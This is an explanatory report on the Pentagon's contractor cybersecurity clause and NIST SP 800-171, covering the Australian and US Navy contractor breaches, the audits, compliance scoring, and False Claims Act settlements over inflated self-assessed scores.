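A proposed change to the contracting rules that would have required companies to secure their networks or risk losing Pentagon business stalled in 2012. Congress then used the 2013 defense authorization act to require cleared contractors to report intrusions and give investigators access, and later that year the Pentagon also made protection a contract requirement. The voluntary program continued alongside the mandatory rules and had 1,300 member companies by May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov (2026).

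## The contract clause that made protection mandatory, 2013 to 2017

On November 18, 2013, the Pentagon added clause 252.204-7012 to its supplement to the federal procurement rules. The clause required contractors to secure certain unclassified technical data on their own networks and to report breaches within 72 hours. Officials had proposed the rule almost two and a half years earlier, in June 2011, and Su Bin's conspiracy to hack contractors was under way throughout that period.

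### How the clause changed

The 2011 proposal covered several kinds of unclassified information at two levels of protection. After 49 respondents commented, officials narrowed it to controlled technical information, which is technical information with a military or space application that the Pentagon allows only certain people to receive. They moved the lower level of protection into a separate government-wide rule, which is where the 15 basic safeguards for federal contract information come from.

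Many respondents wanted the Department of Defense to wait for the National Archives, which was writing government-wide rules for controlled unclassified information (CUI). In its notice of the final rule, the department replied that nobody knew when the Archives' rules would be ready and that it already had the authority to protect technical information.

The first version of the clause listed security measures that officials had picked from NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of controls for federal computer systems. A contractor could leave one out if it explained in writing why the measure didn't apply or what equivalent it was using.

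The Pentagon rewrote the clause through an interim rule in 2015 and a final rule in 2016. The new text covered other kinds of CUI as well as technical information. It also replaced the table with NIST SP 800-171, a standard for organizations outside the federal government, and gave contractors until December 31, 2017, to meet it. In the meantime, a company that won a contract had 30 days to tell the Pentagon's chief information officer which requirements it hadn't yet met. This applied only to contracts awarded before October 2017, so the Pentagon stopped receiving these lists just as the standard became fully binding.

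### What a contractor must do

The clause protects "covered defense information," which in practice means CUI that a company handles for a Pentagon contract. Under the codified text, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), information can qualify if the Pentagon identifies it in the contract and supplies it, or if the contractor collects, develops, receives or stores it while doing the work. An engineering drawing the contractor makes itself can therefore be covered.

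The contractor must provide "adequate security" on every unclassified system that processes, stores or transmits this information. The clause defines that as protection proportionate to the likelihood and consequences of a loss. For a company's own network, the minimum is NIST SP 800-171, and a company that has reason to think the minimum isn't enough must do more. A company can ask the chief information officer to agree that a requirement doesn't apply or that another measure works equally well.

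Revision 2 of the standard groups its 110 requirements into 14 families, 12 of which were already in the 2013 table. The largest, access control, includes limiting a system to authorized users and limiting each user to the functions they need. Another family requires multifactor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password, for most logins. The rest cover technical work, such as keeping logs, fixing software flaws and scanning for weaknesses, and office routines, such as escorting visitors and wiping old drives before throwing them away.

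The standard also requires two documents. A system security plan describes the network and how the company meets each requirement. A plan of action lists the requirements the company doesn't yet meet and how it will meet them. The clause sets a deadline for meeting the whole standard but doesn't limit how many requirements a company can leave in its plan of action, so it was debatable what a company with a long list had promised.

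A contractor that keeps CUI with an outside cloud provider must ensure that the provider's security is equivalent to the "Moderate" baseline of FedRAMP, the program for approving cloud services for federal agencies. The provider must also comply with the clause's terms on reporting and evidence.

### Reporting a breach

The 72 hours start when a contractor discovers a cyber incident, meaning anything done through computer networks that compromises a system or its information, or that could harm them. The contractor must report the incident through a Pentagon website, which requires an approved digital certificate. It must also work out which computers, accounts and data the intruders reached, and send any malicious software it isolates to the Defense Cyber Crime Center.

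The contractor must keep images (complete copies) of the affected systems and its records of network traffic for at least 90 days after reporting, so that the Pentagon can request them and assess the damage. One respondent in the 2011 consultation put the cost of equipment for capturing such images at $25,000. Officials estimated $300, assuming an average of one affected machine a month and a $100 drive for each of the three copies a company would hold at any time.

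Estimates of the paperwork differed almost as widely. Officials first assumed one incident every two years and an hour per report. They raised this to five reports a year at three and a half hours each, or 17.5 hours a year, based on data from the voluntary program. One respondent estimated 70 reports a year at five hours each, or 350 hours a year.

Companies also worried that their incident reports would be used against them. Under the Pentagon's policy, an incident isn't by itself evidence that a contractor's security was inadequate, and officials must protect information that identifies the company. But in 2013 the Pentagon declined to promise that companies would be safe from penalties if they reported.

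The current clause also addresses part of the problem the Senate found at Transportation Command. A contractor must report an incident that affects its ability to provide airlift, sealift or other support that its contract designates as critical, even if the affected system holds no CUI. But an airline might still not have to report an intruder who only observes its network.

### A drawing three tiers down

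Suppose an aircraft maker has a contract with the Pentagon and buys its landing gear from a supplier. The supplier buys forgings from a forge, and the forge pays a small machine shop to finish a pin. To finish the pin, the shop needs a drawing that counts as CUI, and the aircraft maker sends that drawing down the chain.

Four contracts must then contain the clause: the Pentagon's with the aircraft maker, the aircraft maker's with the landing gear company, the landing gear company's with the forge, and the forge's with the shop. Under the clause's last paragraph, each contractor must copy the text, changing only the names of the parties, into any subcontract whose performance will involve CUI. The 2013 version went into every subcontract, whether or not it involved sensitive data. Each contractor must also judge whether the information it passes on still counts as CUI, and consult the Pentagon's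 contracting officer if necessary. If the aircraft maker could describe the pin without revealing anything controlled, the shop might not need the clause.

The shop first has to find out where the drawing goes. It may arrive by email, sit on an office computer and a backup drive, and end up on the machine that cuts the metal. The 110 requirements apply to each system that handles it. If the shop's email runs on a cloud service that doesn't meet the FedRAMP baseline, the shop has to change services or receive the drawing some other way.

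If the shop then discovers an intruder on its office computer, it reports to the Pentagon directly. The Pentagon's website assigns the report a number, which the shop gives to the forge, and the forge passes it up through the landing gear company to the aircraft maker. The aircraft maker learns that something happened three tiers down, but the clause doesn't entitle it to the report. In 2013 the prime contractor had to report its subcontractors' incidents, and respondents objected that this could expose their proprietary information. Direct reporting protects the shop's secrets but leaves its customers less informed.

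Before a breach, almost nobody can see whether the shop is complying. The Pentagon has no contract with it. The forge does, but the clause doesn't give it a right to inspect the shop's computers, and it is unlikely to have anyone who could judge their security. Unless a customer insists on more, the first evidence of the shop's security may be the incident report, which the shop can file only if it notices the intruder. The Pentagon later added compliance scores and then certification to address this.

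### Why contractors vouched for themselves

Under a companion provision, a company that submits an offer thereby represents that it will implement NIST SP 800-171. It doesn't have to send in its security plan or any test results. The provision's current text is in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul* (2026).

Several respondents to the 2011 proposal pointed out that it included no certification and little oversight. Officials answered that the rule wasn't meant to change the existing penalties for breaking a contract. The office administering each contract would ensure that the contractor had a process for meeting the standard, and the contracting officer would decide whether to audit.

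Officials said little in defense of self-declaration, so their reasons have to be inferred from their other replies. One was cost, since they wanted to keep the burden on contractors low. They argued that the expense was reasonable because the required measures were mainstream industry practice. Contractors could include the expense in their overheads and recover some of it through their prices, but the government wouldn't pay for it directly.

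The number of firms probably mattered too. The Pentagon estimated that the 2013 rule would affect 6,555 contractors. Inspecting them all would have been about half as much work as inspecting today's 12,500 cleared facilities, which the government doesn't have the staff to do. The 6,555 estimate now looks far too low. The Pentagon's 2025 estimate of the entities that will need Level 2 or Level 3 certification is about twenty times higher, though part of the difference comes from the wider range of information now covered and part from the later estimate's generous assumptions.

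Speed was a third consideration, since officials had already refused to wait for the National Archives. The Pentagon could put a clause into new contracts immediately, but it had neither the trained assessors nor the means of accrediting them that a certification system would have required.

Small firms objected mostly to the cost. Respondents wrote that few small businesses had the basic computer infrastructure to comply, that compliance would take up a larger share of their overheads than of a big company's, and that some would have to leave the defense market. Two respondents wanted an exemption for small businesses, and one proposed phasing the rules in.

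Officials refused the exemption, arguing that a company's size doesn't excuse it from protecting technical information. An intruder who wants a drawing doesn't care whether it comes from a large firm or a small one. Officials accepted that most small businesses had less sophisticated security and would have to spend more. As a rule of thumb, they put a small firm's spending on computer security at 0.5% of revenue, or $15,000 a year for a shop with sales of $3 million. That figure is for security spending in general, so it doesn't show what a shop with no security staff would have to spend to meet a specific list of requirements.

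Some respondents doubted that the clause's benefits would justify its cost. Officials conceded that they couldn't calculate a break-even point, because information is hard to price and attackers adapt to each new defense. They went ahead anyway, which seems right given what contractors had already lost. But they had no estimate of how many thefts the clause would prevent, and without inspections they would have trouble making one later.

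### What the clause leaves out

Information that the government fails to mark is a weak point. In 2013, the definition of controlled technical information depended partly on the restrictive label that the Pentagon was supposed to put on it. Now the information only has to qualify for such a label, so an unmarked drawing can be covered. A commentary on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' articles, warns companies that they can't rely solely on the Pentagon or on labels to tell them what to protect. The advice is legally sound, but a machine shop that receives an unmarked drawing is in a poor position to guess how the Pentagon would have labeled it.

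The clause also does little about insiders. NIST SP 800-171 requires companies to screen people before giving them access to CUI and to train staff to recognize signs of insider threats. But each company decides how to screen, and no government investigator checks the result, as one would for a security clearance. The reporting duty covers actions taken through computer networks, so an employee who photographs a drawing on the workshop floor may not trigger it. Officials also decided in 2013 that the rule didn't cover voice information, so it doesn't apply to an employee who reads the drawing's dimensions over the phone.

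Other gaps come from the type of agreement. The Pentagon's instructions require the clause in solicitations and contracts, except those solely for off-the-shelf products. Grants and cooperative agreements are different instruments, and an "other transaction" agreement includes the clause's protections only if the two sides negotiate them. A university could therefore receive a Pentagon grant without taking on any duty under the clause, but it gets no special treatment when working under a contract. When respondents argued that the controls were unsuitable for academic settings, officials replied that the information needed the same protection wherever it was.

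### The version in force

The clause is still numbered 252.204-7012, but its text in the codified regulations is outdated. The Pentagon is rewriting its procurement supplement in two steps, according to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026). The first step, effective February 1, 2026, is a set of class deviations that instruct contracting officers to use new wording in place of the codified rules. The second is formal rulemaking.

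The codified clause, dated May 2024, applies whichever version of NIST SP 800-171 is current when the Pentagon issues a solicitation. Its June 2026 replacement specifies Revision 2, as did an earlier deviation summarized in ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*. Otherwise, contractors would have to meet the third revision, which NIST has since published. The accompanying policy text has moved from subpart 204.73 to section 240.370. The clause's requirement for adequate security hasn't changed, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'*. The 2026 wording still gives contractors until December 31, 2017, to comply.

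The July 2026 suspension of outside assessments left the clause in force, as the National Law Review explained at the time. A further deviation on September 3 didn't change that, according to *CMMC Phase 2 Pause* by Kiteworks, which sells compliance software. Contractors must still attest that they meet the standard, Washington Technology reported that month in *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026).

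## Two contractor breaches, 2016 to 2018

Contractors had until December 31, 2017, to meet NIST SP 800-171. One of the two thefts came before that deadline and the other came after it. In July 2016 an intruder broke into a small engineering firm in Australia. In January and February 2018, hackers stole submarine warfare data from a contractor to the US Navy. Australian investigators have explained the first theft almost step by step, but most public information about the second comes from one newspaper story.

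### The break-in in Australia

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), a government body, disclosed the first theft in its threat report of October 2017. It described the victim as a small company "with contracting links to national security projects," as quoted in Bisson's *F-35 fighter jet secrets stolen from Australian defence contractor in ‘extensive’ hack*. Much more detail came the next day at a conference in Sydney from Mitchell Clarke, who had worked on the case and managed incident response at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic spy agency.

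The victim was an aerospace engineering firm with about 50 employees, which Clarke called a "mum and dad type business," according to SBS News' *Top secret information about fighter jets, navy ships stolen*. It was four levels of subcontracting below prime contractors such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The one person who ran its IT had been in the job for nine months.

iTnews published the fullest account of the talk. The firm ran its IT helpdesk website on a server that anyone on the internet could reach. The website's software had a flaw that let a visitor upload files of any kind, and the firm hadn't fixed it, although the flaw was about 12 months old. The intruder used it to upload China Chopper, a web shell. This is a small script that, once it sits on a web server, lets someone elsewhere control the machine.

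The intruder then ran a tool that collects login details from a Windows computer's memory. It captured the name and password of an administrator account that the firm had set up with the same password on every machine, so the intruder could log in to all of them. From the helpdesk server, the intruder went to the domain controller, which checks logins for the whole network, and copied every username and a scrambled version of every password. Some of the most powerful accounts had simple passwords, which were easy to recover from the scrambled versions.

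At that point the intruder could access any part of the network. Clarke's team saw logins to "pretty much every server" and to the email accounts of the chief engineer and two colleagues.

The intruder began taking data about two weeks after the break-in, according to Zeus News' *Secret F-35, P-8, C-130 data stolen in Australian defence contractor hack*. The intruder compressed and encrypted about 30 GB from the firm's document-sharing system into two 4 GB files, disguised the files as pictures, put them in a folder open to the web and downloaded them. Clarke saw "no amazing tradecraft" in this.

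The files covered the F-35 fighter, the P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft, the C-130 transport, a kit that turns ordinary bombs into guided ones, and a few Australian naval vessels. One file was a wireframe drawing of a new ship, detailed enough to show that the captain's chair was a meter from the navigator's.

A "partner organisation," which Clarke didn't name, knew about the activity in July but needed until the start of November to complete the legal and regulatory steps for telling the Australians. The intruder was still active on the network when investigators turned up unannounced at the firm's office. The staff suspected a scam and rang the hotlines of both agencies involved, and both agencies told them that nobody was coming.

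The investigators also found internet-facing services that still used their factory usernames and passwords, "admin/admin" and "guest/guest," though the intruder hadn't needed them.

Nobody has publicly established who did it. Clarke's team thought the intruder was a state or a group of similar skill. AFP's story, *F-35 stealth fighter data stolen in Australia defence hack* (2017), noted that Chinese hackers widely use China Chopper, but this is weak evidence at best, since others can use it too. Christopher Pyne, the minister for defence industry, said it could have been a state, a non-state actor or "someone who was working for another company."

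Officials and the press also disagreed about how much the theft mattered. SBS News called the data "top secret," but in the same story an ACSC spokesperson described it as commercially sensitive and unclassified. Pyne called it "commercial" and said it was "not classified and it is not dangerous in terms of the military." He was probably right about the classification, but the rest of his description is harder to accept because American export law restricted much of this data because of its military use.

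### Which rules could have helped the Australian firm

At least one American rule applied to the firm, which had passed the vetting required under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US export controls on military technology. Clarke said that an application is usually "two or three pages" long and has only basic questions about security. ITAR mainly governs who may receive the information, so it is not surprising that the firm could pass and still have "admin" as a password.

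It is unclear whether the DFARS 7012 clause applied, because Clarke didn't say whom the firm was working for. If the contracts began with the Pentagon, as they may have for the F-35 work, the clause should have been copied into every subcontract, and a single omission would have kept it from reaching the firm. If they began with Australia's defense department, as they presumably did for the Australian ships, there was no reason to include the American clause. The firm may well have had both kinds of drawings in the same folder, with a US security standard covering only some of them.

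Even if the clause applied, the deadline for meeting the standard was more than a year away when the intruder broke in, so an unpatched server wasn't necessarily a breach of contract.

If the firm had met all 110 requirements, though, it would have fixed the known software flaw that the intruder used to get in. Limiting each account to what its user needed would have ruled out a master password for every machine, so the break-in might have stayed at the helpdesk. Multifactor authentication would have made the factory-default logins and recovered passwords much less useful. The theft depended on several basic failures in a row, and the standard covers nearly all of them. ACSC (2017) similarly claimed that its own eight baseline measures would have prevented or limited every compromise the Directorate had investigated in the past several years. "Prevented or limited" is broad, and an agency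 tends to favor its own list, but this case fits the claim.

The duty to report within 72 hours would not have helped, because the company never discovered the intrusion itself. The important delay was the government's, between July and November. It is unclear how much data a faster warning would have saved. The intruder got in by mid-July and began taking data about two weeks later, so the partner may have learned of the break-in just before or just after the 30 GB left. An earlier warning would at least have spared the firm three more months of the intruder reading its email.

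The harder problem is that the firm had one IT person. Clarke refused to blame that person, saying nobody could have secured the whole network alone. The same person would have had to meet a clause with 110 requirements. The firm would have needed more money, an outside service to run its systems, or customers who let it view drawings on their computers without sending it copies. A contract can force a firm to choose among these, but only if somebody checks. Checking this firm would have been easy, since trying to log in to its public services with "admin" would have revealed most of the problem.

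Clarke concluded that the Australian government needed to be more specific in its contracts about the security controls it required. The Pentagon had already done that in 2013, which makes the Navy case a useful comparison.

### The theft from a Navy contractor

On June 8, 2018, the Washington Post reported that Chinese government hackers had stolen 614 GB of data from a company working for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Newport, Rhode Island, which develops submarines and underwater weapons. The Herald of Everett, Washington, carried the story as *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare*. The Post's sources were American officials who spoke anonymously about an ongoing investigation. They didn't name the contractor, and its size and how the hackers got in aren't public.

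Much of the data concerned Sea Dragon, a project to put a supersonic anti-ship missile on American submarines by 2020. The Pentagon had requested or spent more than $300 million on it since late 2015 but had said almost nothing about it publicly except that it would combine an existing weapon with an existing Navy platform. The hackers also took signals and sensor data, submarine radio room information related to cryptographic systems, and the electronic warfare library of the Navy's submarine development unit.

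James Stavridis, a retired admiral, told the Post that the electronic warfare library could show China how much the Americans know about its radars. The sensor data could help China work out how far away American forces could detect its submarines.

The Navy was leading the investigation with help from the FBI. According to the Post, investigators attributed the theft to a Guangdong province branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian spy agency. China had promised in 2015 to stop hacking companies for commercial gain, but both governments regarded spying on military technology as outside that promise, so it did not protect contractors from this kind of theft.

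The Navy didn't confirm the details, but it asked the Post to withhold some facts about the missile because publishing them could harm national security. It would have had little reason to ask if the story had been wrong. Senator Jack Reed of Rhode Island called the case "very serious" after meeting the head of the Navy, according to The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Hackers Steal Trove of U.S. Navy Sub Data* (2018). So the core of the story is probably right, though the 614 GB figure and the attribution to the ministry rest on the unnamed officials.

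### Unclassified files that add up to a secret

All of this data was on the contractor's unclassified network. The officials told the Post that the material "when aggregated, would be considered classified." In other words, someone could properly have treated each file as unclassified, even though the files together revealed information that the government would have classified in a single document.

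In an invented example, one file gives the dates of a series of missile tests, another gives the submarine's depth on those dates, and a third lists which launches failed. None of them reveals much alone, but someone who has all three can work out the depths from which the submarine can't fire, which an enemy captain would want to know.

Aggregation is a problem for any system that sorts information by document, because the person who labels a file sees only that file. Over the years, a contractor's shared drive fills up with properly labeled files, and no one has the job of deciding when the collection as a whole has become secret. The DFARS 7012 clause doesn't help much. It sets the same minimum standard for a machine shop with one drawing as for a company with 614 GB, and it doesn't limit how much a contractor may keep together. Contractors must go beyond the minimum when necessary, but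 a contractor may not know what its files would reveal in combination, and the Navy, which might know, doesn't see the drive.

The two obvious remedies both have drawbacks. The Navy could treat large collections as classified from the start, which would require cleared staff, approved systems and secure rooms, and would slow down engineers who share routine files all day. Or it could make contractors split collections across separate systems and delete what they no longer need. That would cost less, but engineers keep old test data because they expect to use it again.

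Neither remedy deals with a thief who collects from several companies. A foreign intelligence service can combine a subcontractor's drawings with files from an overseas firm, even if neither company lost anything classified.

### Which rules applied to the Navy contractor

The legal position is much clearer than in Australia. The company worked for a Navy center, and the grace period for meeting the standard had ended shortly before the first breach, so some version of the clause almost certainly applied. Which version would depend on the date of the contract.

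No one can say which of the 110 requirements would have stopped the hackers without knowing how they got in or which requirements the company met. The company might have complied fully and still been breached by skilled hackers, or it might have had a long list of unmet requirements in its plan of action. Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst, told the Post that the ministry's hackers were more skilled than the Chinese military's and much better at hiding. If the company had studied its logs, it could perhaps have noticed 614 GB leaving, but hackers can send that much in small pieces over a long period.

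The company may have reported the breach to the government, as it was required to. Asked about the theft, a Navy spokesman said that companies must notify the government of incidents affecting networks with controlled unclassified information (CUI). Defense News wrote that this "had occurred in this instance," which could mean that the company reported or only that there was an incident to report. The Navy's statement, as DW quoted it, only described the rule. Either way, the breaches went on from January into February, so any report came too late to protect the data or didn't end the intrusion quickly. A report could still help the Pentagon learn what China now knew, and by June its damage assessment office had finished an assessment, which it hasn't published.

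The rules for classified information would probably have made the biggest difference. If the Navy had classified the collection, the company would have needed a system approved for classified work to store it. In the 2009 F-35 case, the intruders couldn't reach the files on computers with no internet connection.

### The Navy's response

The Secretary of Defense asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate contractors' cybersecurity, and the Navy acted separately. On September 28, 2018, James Geurts, the Navy's head of acquisition, issued a memo with stricter terms for contracts that posed enough risk to a critical program or technology, according to Miles & Stockbridge's *DOD Contractor Cybersecurity*. These contractors had to give the government their full security plans to evaluate. They also had to meet the difficult requirements, such as multifactor authentication, immediately,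 according to Crowell & Moring's *Navy Makes Waves By Increasing Cybersecurity Requirements* (2018). The deadline for those requirements had passed nine months earlier, which suggests that the Navy didn't believe its most important suppliers had met it.

Two weeks later the Secretary of the Navy, Richard Spencer, ordered an outside review of the whole department, including the Marine Corps, after "several significant compromises of classified and sensitive information." The reviewers made 31 site visits and held 85 interviews with officials and company executives. *Cybersecurity Readiness Review* (Bayer, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019) presented the results in March 2019. The reviewers didn't investigate particular incidents, so the review adds no facts about the Sea Dragon theft.

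They concluded that the Navy's system of relying on information sharing and on suppliers to report their own breaches "has demonstrably failed." The Navy knew of only a very small share of the incidents and fully investigated fewer still. Companies were often slow to report despite the 72-hour rule, partly to avoid embarrassment. They then took time to hand over their logs, and the Defense Cyber Crime Center had too few people to examine them. The analysis could take months or years, and by then the warning was of little use to other companies.

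Bayer and colleagues also found that nobody had enforced the stricter terms' deadlines or added the extra audits, and that the Navy's investigators hadn't received permission to scan contractors' networks. The Pentagon had told its largest contractors to track their subcontractors' compliance but held no one accountable for doing so. The reviewers wrote that contractors continued to "hemorrhage critical data."

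The review gives no figures for these claims and often uses warlike language. But its authors had access to senior people, and their description of enforcement matches what one would expect from the clause, which relies on companies to assess their own compliance.

Their remedies for contractors were milder than their diagnosis. They wanted the Navy to brief its suppliers monthly on threats to their programs, include them in deciding what most needed protection, and work with trade associations to help subcontractors. They reasoned that companies want to protect their own intellectual property and would defend it well if they knew the danger. That is plausible for a firm that owns a valuable design, but a machine shop finishing someone else's part has much less to lose from a stolen drawing. The Australian firm would have needed more staff before a briefing could help it much.

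The review criticized the Navy for valuing compliance with checklists over results, yet for contractors it mainly called for the Navy to enforce the checklist it already had. This is probably defensible, because a checklist is a good measure of security for a firm that uses "guest" as a password, but a poor one for an organization that already does the basics.

They found that the Navy had also accumulated a great deal of sensitive unclassified information on its unclassified networks, to which it had traditionally given every member access. Its leaders could hardly expect contractors to be more careful with such collections than the Navy was.

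On January 31, 2019, before the review was finished, the Navy began requiring that its senior leaders receive a report whenever hackers took CUI from a Navy contractor's network. The U.S. Navy's *Defense Industrial Base Incident Reporting Requirements* (2019) gave the damage assessment office three business days to send the report after hearing from the Defense Cyber Crime Center, even if details were missing. The first report went out on February 22. The requirement addresses part of the problem at Transportation Command, which hadn't known of breaches that the center knew about. It can't speed up the earlier steps, in which the contractor has to notice the intruder and decide to report.

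The Navy's template for these reports is marked "Secret," although the stolen information is by definition unclassified. There may be good reason for this, since a list of what an enemy has taken is useful to that enemy. But Bayer and colleagues complained that the government often classifies its knowledge of breaches so highly that it is difficult to share, and the next company the hackers target may have no one cleared to read it.

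## Later breaches and false compliance scores, 2018 to 2026

In June 2018, after the theft from the Navy contractor, the Secretary of Defense requested an investigation, which became an audit of how well companies protected controlled unclassified information (CUI). Until then the Pentagon had mostly taken companies' word that they met NIST SP 800-171. Over the next eight years auditors, consultants, government assessors and disgruntled employees checked some of those claims and found that a good number were wrong.

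### The 2019 audit

For its 2019 *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks*, the DoD Inspector General picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with Pentagon contracts worth $1 million or more. It couldn't assess 17 of them, because the contract had expired, the company had no CUI, or it kept the CUI on government-supplied systems. It assessed the other nine and added a tenth from an earlier audit of missile defense contractors. The contractors weren't chosen at random, so the results don't give a failure rate for the whole industry. But the nine were experienced defense contractors, with 3,374 contracts between them.

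One of the ten contractors used government equipment. Auditors tested the other nine contractors' networks and found weaknesses in all of them. Eight contractors left idle sessions open too long or allowed too many wrong passwords. Seven didn't enforce strong passwords, six were slow to fix known vulnerabilities, and six didn't protect CUI on removable media. Three gave people more access than their jobs required. The audit's summary reports that seven contractors fell short on multifactor authentication, but its detailed account names nine. Two of those didn't use it on their networks, and seven didn't require it on every workstation.

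The companies had different reasons for not using multifactor authentication. A system administrator at one told the auditors that it was a financial hardship for small businesses, and didn't believe it was standard for them. Another company thought that good physical security made it unnecessary. A third turned it on during the audit, so presumably it had been off mainly because nobody had checked.

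Whether some of the findings count as failures depends on how strictly one reads the rules. The auditors wanted the Pentagon to require passwords of at least 15 characters and to lock accounts after 15 minutes of inactivity. The chief information officer's deputy refused, arguing that the government-wide rules on CUI didn't allow the Pentagon to set stricter requirements. The inspector general disagreed. Two of the audit's recommendations, including one to the chief information officer, were still open in May 2025, according to a DoD Inspector General listing.

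The Pentagon's own offices did badly too. They hadn't checked companies' networks before awarding contracts, and they often failed to mark CUI or to tell companies what kind they would handle. They didn't always know which contracts involved CUI, so the Pentagon couldn't tell how much of its information contractors held. In May 2018 the Pentagon had made DCSA responsible for overseeing CUI as well as classified information, but DCSA hadn't started overseeing CUI by February 2019.

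The auditors also found that classified information had spilled onto a contractor's internal network, a commercial cloud service and a webmail server. Neither the contractor nor the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which managed the contract, dealt with the spill promptly, and the information stayed unprotected on the cloud service and the webmail server for almost two years.

Later audits came to similar conclusions. By 2023 the DoD Inspector General had issued five reports since 2018 on contractors' inconsistent compliance, according to a special report from that office. A 2022 audit of universities and companies that do military research found that they were failing to protect CUI on their networks, Inside Defense reported.

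### How the score works

In 2020 the Pentagon started to require a compliance score from contractors. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *NIST Requirement Notice* reproduces the scoring method, which is dated June 24, 2020. The requirement applied to contracts awarded or extended after November 30, 2020. Other existing contracts were exempt, including those that the DoD Inspector General examined for its *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies*.

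A company starts with 110 points, one for each requirement in the standard, and subtracts points for every requirement it doesn't meet. According to Ancitus, an online guide to the standard, it loses five points for an unmet requirement if the failure could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of CUI, three if the effect would be "specific and confined," and one if it would be limited or indirect. Only a few requirements allow partial credit. For instance, a company loses five points if it doesn't use multifactor authentication and three if it uses it only for remote and privileged users.

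Suppose a machine shop uses multifactor authentication only for remote and privileged users (minus 3 points) and encrypts its files with a product the government hasn't validated (minus 3). It also fails four five-point requirements (minus 20), two three-point ones (minus 6) and eight one-point ones (minus 8). It loses 40 points and scores 70, although it fully meets 94 of the 110 requirements. Another shop that meets 94 requirements could score between 30 and 94, depending on which 16 it fails.

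The lowest possible score is -203. Ancitus counts 44 five-point requirements, 14 three-point ones and 52 one-point ones, which would give -204. The one-point difference probably comes from the requirement to have a system security plan, because a company without a plan can't calculate a score.

The company normally assesses itself. Under the clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), it could send the result to the Pentagon by encrypted email for posting in the Supplier Performance Risk System, a database. The same clause requires the company to give government assessors access to its facilities, systems and staff if they want to assess it more thoroughly.

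There is no universal passing score. A company could post -50 and still meet the requirement to post a score, but it would be admitting to the government in writing that it didn't meet a standard it had promised to meet. That made an honest low score awkward for any company that had been vouching for itself since 2017, while a falsely high score was easy to submit.

### What rechecks found

MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company its score was actually -142. MORSECORP didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

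A score of 104 means that a company has lost only six points. To reach -142, it has to lose 252, which by Ancitus's counts means failing at least 56 of the 110 requirements. Companies don't usually lose dozens of security measures in the 18 months that separated the two scores, though changes to the network or different readings of the requirements might explain some of the gap. MORSECORP also admitted that it hadn't fully implemented the standard at any time between January 2018 and February 2023, and that it had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems until January 2021.

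Government assessors found an even larger gap at LOGZONE, a logistics contractor in Huntsville, Alabama. LOGZONE gave itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021, according to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026). In February 2024 the Defense Contract Management Agency scored it at -170, which is possible only with at least 76 failed requirements. These are allegations that LOGZONE settled, whereas MORSECORP admitted the facts in its case.

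Georgia Tech's research corporation reported a compliance score of 98. According to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act*, the government alleged that the score was for a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment and that computers used for sensitive cyber-defense research had no antivirus tools.

These cases don't show how common false scores are, because prosecutors pursue the worst ones. A company that reported 95 when it should have reported 80 would be unlikely to appear in a press release. But the rule allowed errors of 246 and 280 points to stand for more than two years, and MORSECORP corrected its score only after a subpoena.

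### How a false score becomes a legal liability

The government's main legal tool against these companies is the False Claims Act, which lets it recover money from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment or causes someone else to submit one. If a contract requires a company to meet NIST SP 800-171 and the company bills the Pentagon knowing that it hasn't met the standard, the Justice Department treats the invoice as a false claim, even if the company delivered the goods on time and was never hacked.

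The score mainly serves as evidence. It shows what the company told the Pentagon, and a consultant's or assessor's report shows how far that was from the truth. If the company had already received such a report, it can't easily claim that it didn't know. Companies that hire consultants and then ignore them are therefore in a worse legal position than before, and some may conclude that it is safer not to ask. (They would still be exposed to government assessors and to their own staff.)

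In October 2021 the Justice Department launched the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative to pursue such cases. It covers companies that knowingly sell deficient security products, misrepresent their practices, or violate their duty to monitor and report breaches (Justice Department, 2022).

Whistleblowers had started the cases behind 11 of the 17 settlements under the initiative by early November 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026). They typically had some responsibility for security or IT at the company. A private person can file a sealed complaint on the government's behalf and receive 15 to 30% of any money recovered, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, which represented the MORSECORP whistleblower who received $851,000.

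The Act also reaches suppliers that have no contract with the Pentagon. Swiss Automation, an Illinois machining business, made parts for prime contractors from drawings that it allegedly failed to protect. It never billed the Pentagon, but the government argued that it had caused false claims, according to the Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*. The whistleblower, a former quality-control manager, received $65,291. The clause gives a prime contractor no right to inspect a machine shop three tiers down, but the shop's employees can sue the shop under the Act.

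### The settlements

These are the main settlements with defense contractors:

| Company | Announced | Amount ($ millions) | Main allegation or admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | July 2022 | 9.0 | Misrepresented its compliance |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | 4.6 | Reported 104; a consultant found -142 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | 8.4 | No security plan for a development system |
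| Aero Turbine and its owner | July 2025 | 1.75 | Missing controls, which they disclosed themselves |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | 0.875 | Reported 98 for a system that didn't exist |
| Swiss Automation | December 2025 | 0.42 | Poor protection of part drawings |
| LOGZONE | June 2026 | 0.51 | Reported 110; government assessors found -170 |
| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | 2.04 | Missing controls on one network |
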